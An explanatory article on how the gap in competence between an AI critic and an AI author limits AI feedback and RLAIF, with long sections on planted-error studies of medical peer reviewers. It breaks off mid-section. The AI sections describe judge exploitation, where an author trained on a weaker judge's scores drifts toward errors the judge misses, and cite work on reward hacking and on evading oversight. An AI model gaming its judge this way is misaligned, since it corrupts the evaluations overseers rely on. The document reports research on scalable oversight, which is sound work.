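# How the capability gap between critic and author limits AI feedback

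## What is the capability gap between a critic and an author?

AI feedback means using an AI model's judgments to train or evaluate an AI model. An author produces work, such as a math solution, a summary or a computer program, and a critic looks for flaws in it. Both are usually language models, though a person can fill either role. A critic whose verdict counts as the score is called a judge. The capability gap is the difference in competence between the author and the critic. It matters because a critic can only report the flaws it notices, and a critic that understands less than the author may notice few of them.

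### How AI feedback works

The critic receives the task, the author's answer and an instruction on how to grade it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common formats: a score for a single answer (such as 1 to 10), a choice between two answers, or a score relative to a reference answer supplied with the task. The last format requires a known correct answer, so the hard cases are the other two. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) had a judge read a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, with no reference answer, and reply whether the final answer was correct. The score was based on how much more probability the judge gave to "Yes" than to "No".

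Developers can use such a score to pick the best of several answers, to rank models, or as a reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the author writes several answers to the same problem, the judge scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the author to make answers with above-average scores more likely. In Wang's runs, the author wrote eight answers per problem, and the cycle ran for 150 to 250 steps. The author is trained only on the judge's scores and is never given information about which answers were right.

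Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the term to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model, rather than a person, chose the better of two answers using a written principle. Much of the appeal is the lower price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that comparing two summaries cost \$0.06 with an AI and \$0.67 with a human. The textbook's figures for 2026 are under \$0.01 for an AI and at least \$1 for a human. As a rule of thumb, it describes human judgments as noisy but not very biased, and AI judgments as consistent but biased. This trade-off favors AI less than it may seem to, because noise tends to average out over thousands of judgments and bias does not.

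A weaker model often judges a stronger one because no better judge is available. The newest model, for example, has no stronger model to check it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe using the previous generation to judge the next as a natural way for development to proceed. They expect people to be in the same position once AI systems become slightly superhuman. Cost is another reason to use a weaker judge. Their training setup took eight verdicts on every answer, which a cheap judge makes affordable. But the critic is not always weaker. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that people who want answers checked often choose a frontier model as the critic, which works as long as the author is a smaller model.

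### Four ways to measure the gap

The easiest measure of the gap is parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model. Developers of open models publish it, and it is a fair guide within one family and generation but a poor one across generations. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found that models' capability per parameter doubled about every three months, so a small recent model can match a much larger old one. Factual knowledge seems to be an exception. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no measurable improvement over time in how much knowledge models of a given size contained. A small new critic may therefore follow an argument as well as a large old one but still miss a wrong date.

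A more direct measure is the solve rate, which is how often the critic succeeds when given the author's task. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from 64 attempts at each problem. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper, also ties capability to accuracy on the task, and describes a judge weaker than both of its advisers as the common case. The gap in solve rates can vary widely, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where they paired five author models with weaker judges. On competitive programming, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the problems and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

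The solve-rate gap can also change sign during a single experiment. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems. The author started slightly below that level, overtook the judge early in training, and peaked at about 73% when trained on the judge's verdicts alone. A label such as "weak judge, strong author" therefore fits most of that run but not its beginning.

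The critic's job is to judge answers rather than solve problems, so a third measure is how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. A common statistic for this is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A critic that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Skill at judging answers is related to skill at solving problems, but they are not the same. In the pairings of Elasky and colleagues, the stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems and reached 76–91% when they only had to check an answer.

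The last measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. It is computed from a player's wins and losses against other players, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. On the website Chatbot Arena, each game is a pair of chatbot answers, and people vote for the one they prefer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use these ratings as a proxy for general ability. They also compute separate ratings for skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight, and use these to model how oversight fails. They concede that the arena ratings may partly reflect what people like rather than how able a model is. An Elo rating is also purely relative, so it does not measure how many wrong answers a critic lets through.

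In Wang's experiments, these measures give different results for the same models. The author has 1.5 billion parameters and solves 61% of the test problems. One judge, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.39 times as many parameters, so it is clearly weaker by size, but it solves 58.5% of the problems, roughly as many as the author. Its AUC on the author's answers is 0.702, slightly above the 0.677 of a second judge that is as large as the author and solves 60.5%. Size alone would have suggested that the small judge was much worse. Wang computed no margin of error for the difference in AUC, so the small judge may not actually be better.

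### Detection, false alarms and over-endorsement

AUC evaluates a critic's scores, but in practice a critic usually has to accept or reject each answer. Suppose an author writes 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and three hypothetical critics review them.

| Critic | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
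| Approves everything | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0% |
| Lenient | 87 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 89% | 20% |
| Strict | 80 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 88% | 80% |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects; papers often call it the true negative rate. When researchers plant errors in a text, it is the share of those errors that the critic names. A false alarm occurs when the critic rejects a right answer or reports a flaw that isn't there. Over-endorsement, a term from Elasky and colleagues, is a tendency to accept wrong work.

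Ranking the three critics by accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, reverses their order of usefulness for finding errors. The critic that approves everything comes first because most of the answers were right.

Real critics can closely resemble the lenient one. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on checking AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which made up only about 7.5% of the total. A critic at exactly 96% and 25% would have an accuracy of about 91%, lower than the 92.5% it would get by approving everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest figure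 of the 14. The study covered a single task and its newest models date from 2025, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks or newer critics.

Researchers avoid the problem with accuracy in several ways. Zhou and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of right answers accepted. The three critics in the table score 50%, 58% and 84% on this measure. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between verdict and truth that is zero when the two are unrelated. Elasky and colleagues compute separate scores for right and wrong answers and average them, because accuracy would reward judges that default to one verdict.

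A detection rate on its own can mislead too, since a critic that rejects everything detects every error. Detection rates are only comparable when the critics accept about the same share of right answers, so Wang sets each judge's threshold to accept 80% of right answers. With these thresholds and before any training, the best judge (AUC 0.885) rejected 84% of wrong answers and the worst (AUC 0.677) rejected 44%.

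### Three uses of a critic

The harm from a missed error depends on how the critic's verdict is used. In the simplest case, the critic judges work that will not change in response, such as a finished paper or a batch of answers from which a user wants the best one. The harm from a mistake is then limited to the item it concerns.

In the second case the critic scores a whole model, so that developers can compare it with others. Here over-endorsement has a less obvious effect, which follows from a formula that Jain and colleagues use. Let *g* be the share of the author's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers the critic accepts, and *d* its detection rate. The critic then approves a share

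*P* = *g·a* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*)

of the answers. If two authors differ in *g* by some amount, their approval rates differ by that amount times (*a* + *d* − 1). For the lenient critic in the table this factor is 0.97 + 0.20 − 1, or about 0.17. An author that is right 90% of the time gets 95% approval, and one that is right 80% of the time gets about 93%. A ten-point difference in quality has shrunk to less than two points. Different critics also give very different absolute figures. For one of the models that Jain and colleagues studied, the 14 critics' estimates of the share of valid feedback ran from 75.2% to 97.6%, and the human experts' figure was 92.8%.

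The formula can correct for a lenient critic if *a* and *d* are the same for every author. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and results from Zhou and colleagues give good reason to doubt it. In their mathematics tests, the critic Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. A capability gap measured by size would not have predicted this, because Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as the critic. The detection rate depends on the author as well as the critic, and this alone can make a comparison between models unfair to the weaker one.

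In the third case, the critic's verdicts train the author, and the two kinds of mistake now have different consequences. Elasky and colleagues point out that a false alarm only withholds a reward from a good answer, while an accepted error teaches the author that flawed reasoning is fine. The author also changes in response to the critic and may drift towards errors the critic misses, which is called judge exploitation.

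A critic that works well in one use may not work well in another. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which are critics trained to output a single number for an answer. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers, and a model's score on their benchmark correlated strongly (0.87, where 1 is perfect) with the quality of the answers it chose. They then trained an author against 17 of the reward models. Benchmark scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about equally good authors, and some of the top scorers helped little because they descended from a different base model than the author. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. None of the four measures of the gap would detect shared descent.

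### Does the gap matter, or only the critic?

Wang distinguishes two easily confused accounts of what determines how many errors a critic misses. On the gap account, the number depends on the difference in capability between critic and author, so a critic that was good enough for last year's author may fail with this year's. On the judge account, it depends on the critic's own skill, whoever the author is.

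Many experiments cannot distinguish the gap account from the judge account, because both predict that a stronger critic will find more errors in the same author's work. It is more informative to keep the critic and change the author, or to strengthen both together. If both are strengthened, the gap account predicts no improvement and the judge account predicts some. A company that always has its previous model judge its next one is in roughly this situation. If the gap account is right, the company's feedback might never become more reliable, however good its models get. Each account could also hold for only some tasks or some range of abilities.

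Wang set up a comparison between two pairings: an author that solves 33% of the problems trains against a judge with 3 billion parameters, and an author that solves 61% trains against a judge with 7 billion. Wang had not recorded most judges' solve rates, so the measure of the gap is a hybrid: the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the author's solve rate, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The first judge is further ahead of its author, with a gap of 2.40 against 1.49, but the second is the better judge, with an AUC of 0.873 against 0.844. If the gap account is right, the first judge should stay accurate at least as long as the second while its author learns to get high scores from it; if the judge account is right, the second should stay accurate at least as long as the first.

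## How many planted errors do scientific peer reviewers find?

In scientific peer review, an editor sends a submitted paper to a few researchers, who report its faults and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Since the 1990s, a few medical journals have tested their reviewers with papers that contained known errors. On average, the reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious ones. Reviewers are roughly the equals of the people whose work they judge, so these experiments give an idea of how much a critic misses when there is no obvious capability gap.

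### How the method works

To measure how many errors a reviewer misses, experimenters need a list of the errors, which nobody has for an ordinary submission. They therefore write errors into a paper that has already passed review or one they have invented. Then they send it to many reviewers and count how many of the planted errors each report names.

The largest of these experiments took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added 14 errors to each paper, nine of which they classed as major and five as minor. All three papers dealt with ways of organizing clinical work, such as medical records and communication. These matter in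 every branch of health care, so the experimenters hoped that few reviewers would find the topic unfamiliar.

Of 1,256 reviewers considered for the study, 609 agreed to take part. They knew that the papers were part of a study, received the journal's standard guidance and no pay, and had three weeks for each review. Two researchers then read every report without knowing who had written it, and independently counted the major errors the reviewer had identified.

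The two counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect agreement). When pairs of editors rated the general quality of the reviews on a standard questionnaire, their agreement was only 0.65. Planted errors have an advantage here, because two people can usually agree on whether a review mentions a particular flaw, even if they disagree about whether the review is good.

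### Results of the BMJ trial

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, gave the detailed error counts for 607 of the reviewers. These reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

The number of errors found varied widely between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average would have found four or five errors, and a reviewer one standard deviation below it would have found at most one.

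The small rise from paper to paper probably means little. Two thirds of the reviewers received training after the first paper, and the weaker reviewers tended to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomization more often than any other error. Randomization is biased when something other than chance influences who ends up in which group. This is among the most serious flaws such a trial can have, because any difference in outcomes may then come from the participants and not from the treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers, who also found fewer errors overall.

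Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to count on reviewers to notice errors, especially those that concern the context of a study. They don't explain why in their summary, but a plausible reason is that a faulty randomization procedure appears in the methods section, and anyone trained to assess trials knows to look for it. A reader may have to compare the paper with something outside it to notice a flaw of context.

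The reviewers' recommendations were much better than their lists of errors. All three papers were bad enough to reject. For the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who went on to review at least one more recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out. Around two thirds of all reviewers therefore reached the right verdict, but on average reviewers named under 30% of the errors.

An editor who only wants to keep a bad paper out of the journal can reject it for two fatal errors as easily as for nine. But if the authors are going to revise the paper, the six or seven errors that the typical reviewer didn't report will probably remain in the next version.

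### Two earlier experiments

In an earlier BMJ study, Godlee and colleagues (1998) planted eight areas of weakness in a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. They wanted to know whether hiding the authors' identities or requiring reviewers to sign their reports would improve the reviews.

The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into five groups. Four groups covered every combination of hidden or visible authors' names and signed or unsigned reports. Reviewers in the fifth group saw the authors' names and reported anonymously, as was usual at the journal, and did not know they were in a study.

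The 221 reviewers who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, and the differences were not statistically significant. Hiding the authors' names seemed to reduce the odds that a reviewer recommended rejection by about half, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.3 to 1.0) only just reaches 1.0, or no effect. If the effect is real, reviewers became more lenient without finding fewer errors.

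The reviewers who did not know about the study also help test whether the artificial setting affected the results, since people who know they are in an experiment might make less effort than usual, or more. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, count 184 reports from the other four groups, which leaves 37 from the unaware reviewers. Godlee and colleagues combined these with the reports from aware reviewers who worked under the same conditions, and the combined average was 1.9. This is a weak test, but it gives no reason to think the artificial setting caused the low counts.

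In the same year, Baxt and colleagues invented a whole manuscript for *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998). It described a placebo-controlled trial in which intravenous propranolol relieved migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, of whom 203 replied.

The 117 reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper found 39% of its major errors, the 67 who recommended revision found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. Overall, the reviewers found about a third. Perhaps most worrying, 68% of them did not notice that the paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results, a flaw that a reader can find without any knowledge of migraine.

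The three experiments agree closely, considering that they used different papers and errors and involved two journals. If anything, their averages may overstate how well reviewers as a whole perform. Nearly half the reviewers in the 1998 BMJ experiment never sent a report, and Bruce and colleagues rate both BMJ experiments as having a high risk of bias from missing participants. In the later one, the dropouts' scores show that they were worse reviewers than those who stayed.

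### Did the reviewers miss the errors or leave them out?

A reviewer can see an error and not mention it. Richard Smith, the BMJ's editor at the time, later wrote that no reviewer had spotted more than five of the eight errors planted for an experiment at the journal, apparently that of Godlee and colleagues. One of the reviewers replied in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had told the journal the paper was unpublishable and probably always would be, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to write a fuller review if the editors wanted one. That review would be credited with only three of the eight errors, but it gave the editors everything they needed to make their decision.

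Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough errors to recommend rejection. That would lower the error counts for those reviewers. Reviewers who let a paper through had no such reason to stop, so if early stopping were the main cause of the low counts, they should have named more errors than the others. They named fewer, both at the BMJ and in the experiment by Baxt and colleagues. They may have noticed some errors and thought them too trivial to mention, but in a paper full of major errors that is also a failure of judgment. The averages therefore probably understate what the stricter reviewers saw, but they can't be far off for the lenient ones.

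How hard reviewers look for errors also seems to depend on what the paper concludes. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers from two orthopedics journals. Some reviewers read a paper with a positive main finding, and others read an otherwise identical version in which the treatments did not differ. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference. They rated the positive version's methods higher, although the methods were the same, and recommended it for publication more often.

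Differences in competence cannot explain this result, since the reviewers came from the same two journals and checked almost the same text. A critic's detection rate can therefore vary even for the same set of errors. Reviewers who like a conclusion may check the work behind it less carefully.

### What training changes

The 2004 trial mainly tested whether training helps reviewers. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomized trial. A second group received a self-teaching package by mail, with exercises based on the same material, and a control group received nothing. The second paper followed two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

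| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Major errors found in paper 3 (of 9) | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine errors than the control group did. The self-taught group also wrote somewhat better reviews, scoring 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 5 against the control group's 2.56. But Schroter and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor. On the third paper, the groups' review scores no longer differed significantly. Their error counts didn't either, after adjusting for each reviewer's initial performance and the number of comparisons.

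The trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, so there is little sign in the table that they forgot what they had learned. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved by more, and those who did a third review also wrote better reviews than before. Two rounds of practice on very bad papers may have taught them something too. The third paper may also have been easier, so the trial cannot settle the matter.

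Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a summary from an organization that reviews medical evidence, is slightly more positive about error detection. It covers ten trials of reviewer training, only one of which had evidence on detecting errors. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90).

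The number of errors and the averages match those for the third paper in the BMJ trial, where Schroter and colleagues reported no significant benefit from training. The two seem to disagree because Cochrane compares all the trained reviewers with the untrained ones, while Schroter and colleagues tested each kind of training separately and made the adjustments just mentioned. Cochrane has low confidence in its estimate. Even if it is right, the trained reviewers missed almost two thirds of the major errors.

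Training that lasts longer than a day might do more. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017), Wong, Strowd and colleagues gave 78 neurology residents (doctors in specialist training) up to five papers to review within a year, each with ten planted errors. Half of the residents had a mentor who was supposed to discuss the reviews with them. At the end, the mentored residents' reviews scored 3.25 out of 5 and the others' scored 3.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

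This was not a strong test of mentoring either. Only 44 residents reviewed the last paper, and the mentored residents who reported how often they met their mentor had done so fewer than three times on average. Wong and colleagues scored the reviews for general quality but did not report how many of the planted errors the residents found.

In both experiments, participants rated the training more favourably than their measured results justified, so a reviewer's feeling of having improved is evidently a poor guide to actual improvement. About four in five of the BMJ reviewers who gave an opinion on their training expected to write better reviews because of it. Wong's mentored residents were more likely than the others to say they now understood research methods better, but scores on a test of statistics and epidemiology fell in both groups.

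The clearest lasting effect of the BMJ training was on reviewers' recommendations. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught reviewers recommended rejection, against 74% of the control group. All the papers in the trial deserved rejection, so these figures can't show whether the training improved reviewers' judgment or merely made them harsher.

### What planted errors do not measure

The lack of a sound paper is one reason these experiments provide very little evidence about false alarms. Schroter and colleagues counted the planted errors that a reviewer named but not the mistaken complaints. A reviewer who names three planted errors and nothing else gets the same score as one who names the same three along with twenty baseless objections, although the second review makes far more work for an author who has to answer every objection.

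A reviewer also gets no credit for finding a real flaw that was already in the original paper. Experimenters cannot simply count every additional complaint as a false alarm, because a paper that passed peer review can still have flaws. Someone would have to judge whether each complaint is justified.

It is also unclear how well planted errors represent natural ones. Nine major errors in one paper is far more than BMJ reviewers normally see. Some reviewers looked up the original publication and realized that someone had added the errors on purpose, which made them search harder. Others who found the original assumed that the paper must be good.

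Natural errors in published papers may be harder to find than planted ones, because authors and reviewers have already caught most of the obvious ones. Planted errors haven't been screened this way, so their difficulty depends on how subtle the experimenters made them.

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, tested readers on natural errors rather than planted ones. They asked 260 people to look for discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that cannot both be true, in the tables and figures of a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The study contained many, such as a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up half a percent of the group.

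The readers missed 95.3% of the 39 discrepancies. 62% of the readers found none, and 82% missed even the easiest one. This is far worse than the results with planted errors, but much of the difference may have other causes. Half of the readers were medical students, the typical reader spent 20 minutes, and many later said that they had read for the paper's conclusions and not checked the numbers. Readers who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes still found only 11.5%. The discrepancies were also mostly numerical, whereas the BMJ's reviewers were looking for flaws in method. So the study does not prove that natural errors are harder to find, but it gives no reason to think that planted ones are unfairly hard.

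The study by Cole and colleagues also shows why experimenters plant errors. The team knew of 37 discrepancies at the start, and its readers found two more. A list of natural errors may always be incomplete, and if it is, the true detection rate is lower than the measured one.

The main limitation of planted-error studies as evidence about the capability gap is that they vary the critic but not the author's work, so they cannot show whether the same reviewers would miss more in the work of a more capable author. Experimenters can also plant only errors they recognize, so the studies cannot include the mistakes that a very able author makes without noticing and that perhaps nobody else would notice either.

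## Do more expert reviewers find more errors and judge more fairly?

A reviewer's expertise can come from seniority, skill in research methods, or work on the same subject as the paper. Seniority hardly predicts how good a review will be. Training in statistics or epidemiology seems to help a little. Reviewers who work on the same subject are probably better at telling strong work from weak, but their closeness to it also biases their scores, upwards in one large study and downwards in another.

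The evidence on detection is mostly indirect, because few researchers have counted the errors that more and less expert reviewers find. Most have used editors' ratings of the reviews instead. These ratings are less precise, because an editor who missed an error in a paper may not realize that the reviewer missed it too.

### Seniority

Editors at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the journal that tested its reviewers with an invented migraine trial, rate every review from 1 to 5. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, asked the journal's reviewers about their careers and compared the answers from 306 of them with the ratings of the 2,856 reviews they wrote in four years. These reviewers were on average almost 16 years past specialist training, and 61% were associate or full professors.

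The analysis asked what distinguishes an acceptable review (3 or higher) from an unacceptable one, and an excellent review (4 or 5) from a merely satisfactory one. Academic rank predicted neither. Nor did having led a funded research project, or formal training in appraising published evidence. Only a few characteristics mattered once Callaham and Tercier had controlled for the others:

| Characteristic of the reviewer | Odds ratio for an acceptable review | Odds ratio for an excellent review |
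|---|---|---|
| Works in a university-run hospital | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| Has reviewed grant applications | 1.89 | not significant |
| Sits on a journal's editorial board | not significant | 1.79 |
| Sits on a research ethics board | 0.60 | 0.72 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that reviewers with the characteristic wrote better reviews. About 93% of all the reviews were acceptable, and an odds ratio of 1.89 would raise a reviewer's chance of writing an acceptable one from 93% to only about 96%. Even with every characteristic from the survey, the model predicted review quality barely better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.52 for acceptable reviews and 0.53 for excellent ones, where guessing gives 0.5. However, the journal stops using reviewers who regularly get low ratings, so the link between these characteristics and review quality might be stronger among people it had not already screened.

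Callaham and Tercier also list youth as a predictor of good reviews in their abstract, but in their results, reviewers with at most ten years of experience did better only in the simpler analysis, which looks at one characteristic at a time. They did find a similar pattern in earlier studies. Evans and colleagues studied 201 reviewers of internal medicine papers and found that those under 40 wrote better reviews. At a radiology journal, Kliewer and colleagues found that ratings fell with age, most steeply around 60. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, Stossel found that reviewers of high rank and reputation had the smallest share of good reviews and refused the most requests.

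The refusals suggest that senior reviewers are short of time. Callaham and Tercier speculate that younger reviewers are more motivated and have fewer competing obligations. If so, senior reviewers may be better at spotting errors but write worse reviews because they put less work into each one. Ratings of finished reviews can't separate ability from effort.

Newcomers to the *Annals* did about as well as its established reviewers. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, followed 46 newcomers, whose reviews received average scores between 3.4 and 3.5. The journal's longer-serving reviewers averaged 3.6, and the difference was not significant. Many of the newcomers had already reviewed for other journals, so they were not complete beginners.

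Houry and colleagues mainly tested whether the best senior reviewers could pass on their skill. They paired 24 of the newcomers with mentors from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers, who discussed the first three papers each newcomer reviewed with them. The mentored reviewers' ratings were 0.1 points higher than the others', with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.6. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, especially as the newcomers contacted their mentors only 2.6 times on average. But the trial provides no evidence that excellent reviewers can easily teach their skill to others.

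### Skill in research methods

Black and colleagues studied reviewers of 420 manuscripts at the BMJ in *What makes a good reviewer and a good review for a general medical journal?* (1998). According to Callaham and Tercier's summary, only being under 40 and having training in epidemiology or statistics were associated with better reviews, and together they explained 2% of the variation in quality. Academic appointments, publications and editorial board membership made no difference.

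Other studies offer even weaker evidence that methods training helps. At the *Annals*, reviewers with a degree in statistics or epidemiology were somewhat more likely to write acceptable reviews, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), and they were no more likely to write excellent ones. Evans and colleagues also found a slight advantage for reviewers trained in research methods, but it disappeared when they controlled for other characteristics.

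Still, methods training is more likely than seniority to improve error detection. Many serious errors in clinical trials are errors of method, and a reviewer has to know how randomization should work to see that it went wrong. The BMJ's training in how to appraise a trial helped reviewers find more planted errors, at least at first. An editor's rating of a review also depends on qualities like tone and helpfulness, so it may understate an advantage in finding errors.

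*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* (Proctor, Dada and colleagues, 2023) cites Black's result as a reason to teach reviewers more about evaluating how researchers carry out their studies. That goes further than the result, because people who choose to study statistics may already have been careful readers. If so, teaching statistics to everyone else would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

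### Novices with a checklist

Inexperienced reviewers can find many problems if someone tells them exactly what to look for. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a report of a randomized trial. After a short online course, each checked one manuscript using a tool called COBPeer.

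The tool covers eight items from CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials. The items include how the researchers randomized patients and what harms occurred, and the tool breaks each one into specific yes-or-no questions. A ninth check compares the manuscript with the public trial register to see whether the researchers changed their primary outcome, the main result they had said they would measure.

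Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices' answers with the reviews that the same manuscripts had received at 24 medical journals, an average of 2.5 per manuscript. They credited the journals' reviewers with finding a problem if at least one of them had mentioned it. Two specialists in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials, assessed each manuscript to establish the ground truth. Across all nine checks, the specialists rated 421 items inadequate and 650 adequate.

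| | Novices with COBPeer | Journals' reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate items detected | 352 of 421 (84%) | 80 of 421 (19%) |
| False alarms on adequate items | 241 of 650 (37%) | 131 of 650 (20%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 73% | 49% |

The novices detected over four times as many problems as the journals' reviewers, but also raised almost twice as many false alarms. The journals' reviewers criticized adequate and inadequate items at almost the same rate, so their balanced accuracy was no better than guessing. Some of their false alarms may have been fair criticism, because the specialists counted an omission only if it would seriously hinder a systematic review.

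The novices' accuracy depended heavily on the question. When they checked whether the manuscript gave the trial's registration, which is easy to look up, they caught 89% of the problems and wrongly flagged only 5% of the adequate manuscripts. When they checked the reporting of harms, they caught 97% of the problems but also flagged 92% of the manuscripts that the specialists considered adequate, so they were rejecting nearly everything. The tool contributed to this because it counted an item as incomplete if a single detail was missing.

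The comparison favoured the novices, who had a tool, a course and only one task, and knew they were in a study. The journals' reviewers had to assess the whole paper, and nobody had specifically asked them to check these items. To measure the effect of experience, Chauvin and colleagues would have had to give senior reviewers the same tool. Still, the comparison suggests that experienced reviewers overlook many problems that a beginner with the right questions can find. Chauvin and colleagues propose that early-career researchers check the reporting while senior reviewers concentrate on whatever needs their expertise.

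### Novices chosen by a test

*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which novices did the whole job of a reviewer at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researchers first had 134 students and recent graduates each review one practice paper. With help from the papers' authors, they then picked the 52 who had written the best reviews and added them to the conference's pool of about 3,000 reviewers.

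Senior researchers who oversaw the reviewing rated each review from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations), without knowing who the novices were. The novices' reviews averaged 2.26, and the main pool's averaged 2.08. The novices reported slightly less expertise than the other reviewers but were just as confident in their reviews.

The novices had several advantages. Stelmakh and colleagues gave them three papers each, while the main pool averaged 5.4, and the papers matched their interests more closely. They could ask a senior researcher questions, and the organizers asked them to correct common mistakes, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Their reviews were two thirds longer, and the raters may have taken length as a sign of quality. The study did not count the errors that either group found.

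Inexperience alone was not an advantage. Volunteers in the main reviewer pool, who were mostly early in their careers, wrote reviews that averaged 2.02, slightly below the 2.11 of the generally more senior reviewers whom the conference had invited. The difference between these volunteers and the 52 novices probably comes from how the novices were selected and the extra support they received, although Stelmakh and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. First-time reviewers may also try harder. At NeurIPS 2020, another large machine learning conference, they wrote somewhat better reviews than people who had reviewed for major conferences before.

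The selection is further evidence that a reviewer's record is a poor guide to quality. The people who chose the best practice reviews did not see the candidates' records. Of all 134 candidates, 36% had reviewed before and 72% had published research, compared with 37% and 77% of the 52 winners. Callaham and Tercier had found much the same among mid-career doctors. Testing people on a review, or rating the reviews they write, seems to be a better way to find good reviewers than reading their CVs.

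### Favoritism towards close work

Unlike seniority or training, a reviewer's closeness to the work varies with the piece being reviewed, and it could affect fairness in two opposite ways. A training handout for grant reviewers, the Health Research Alliance's *Types of Bias* (2024), defines "expertise bias" as the tendency of experts to judge more harshly than non-experts and to prefer approaches like their own. When experts review work that resembles their own, the harshness should lower their scores and the preference should raise them.

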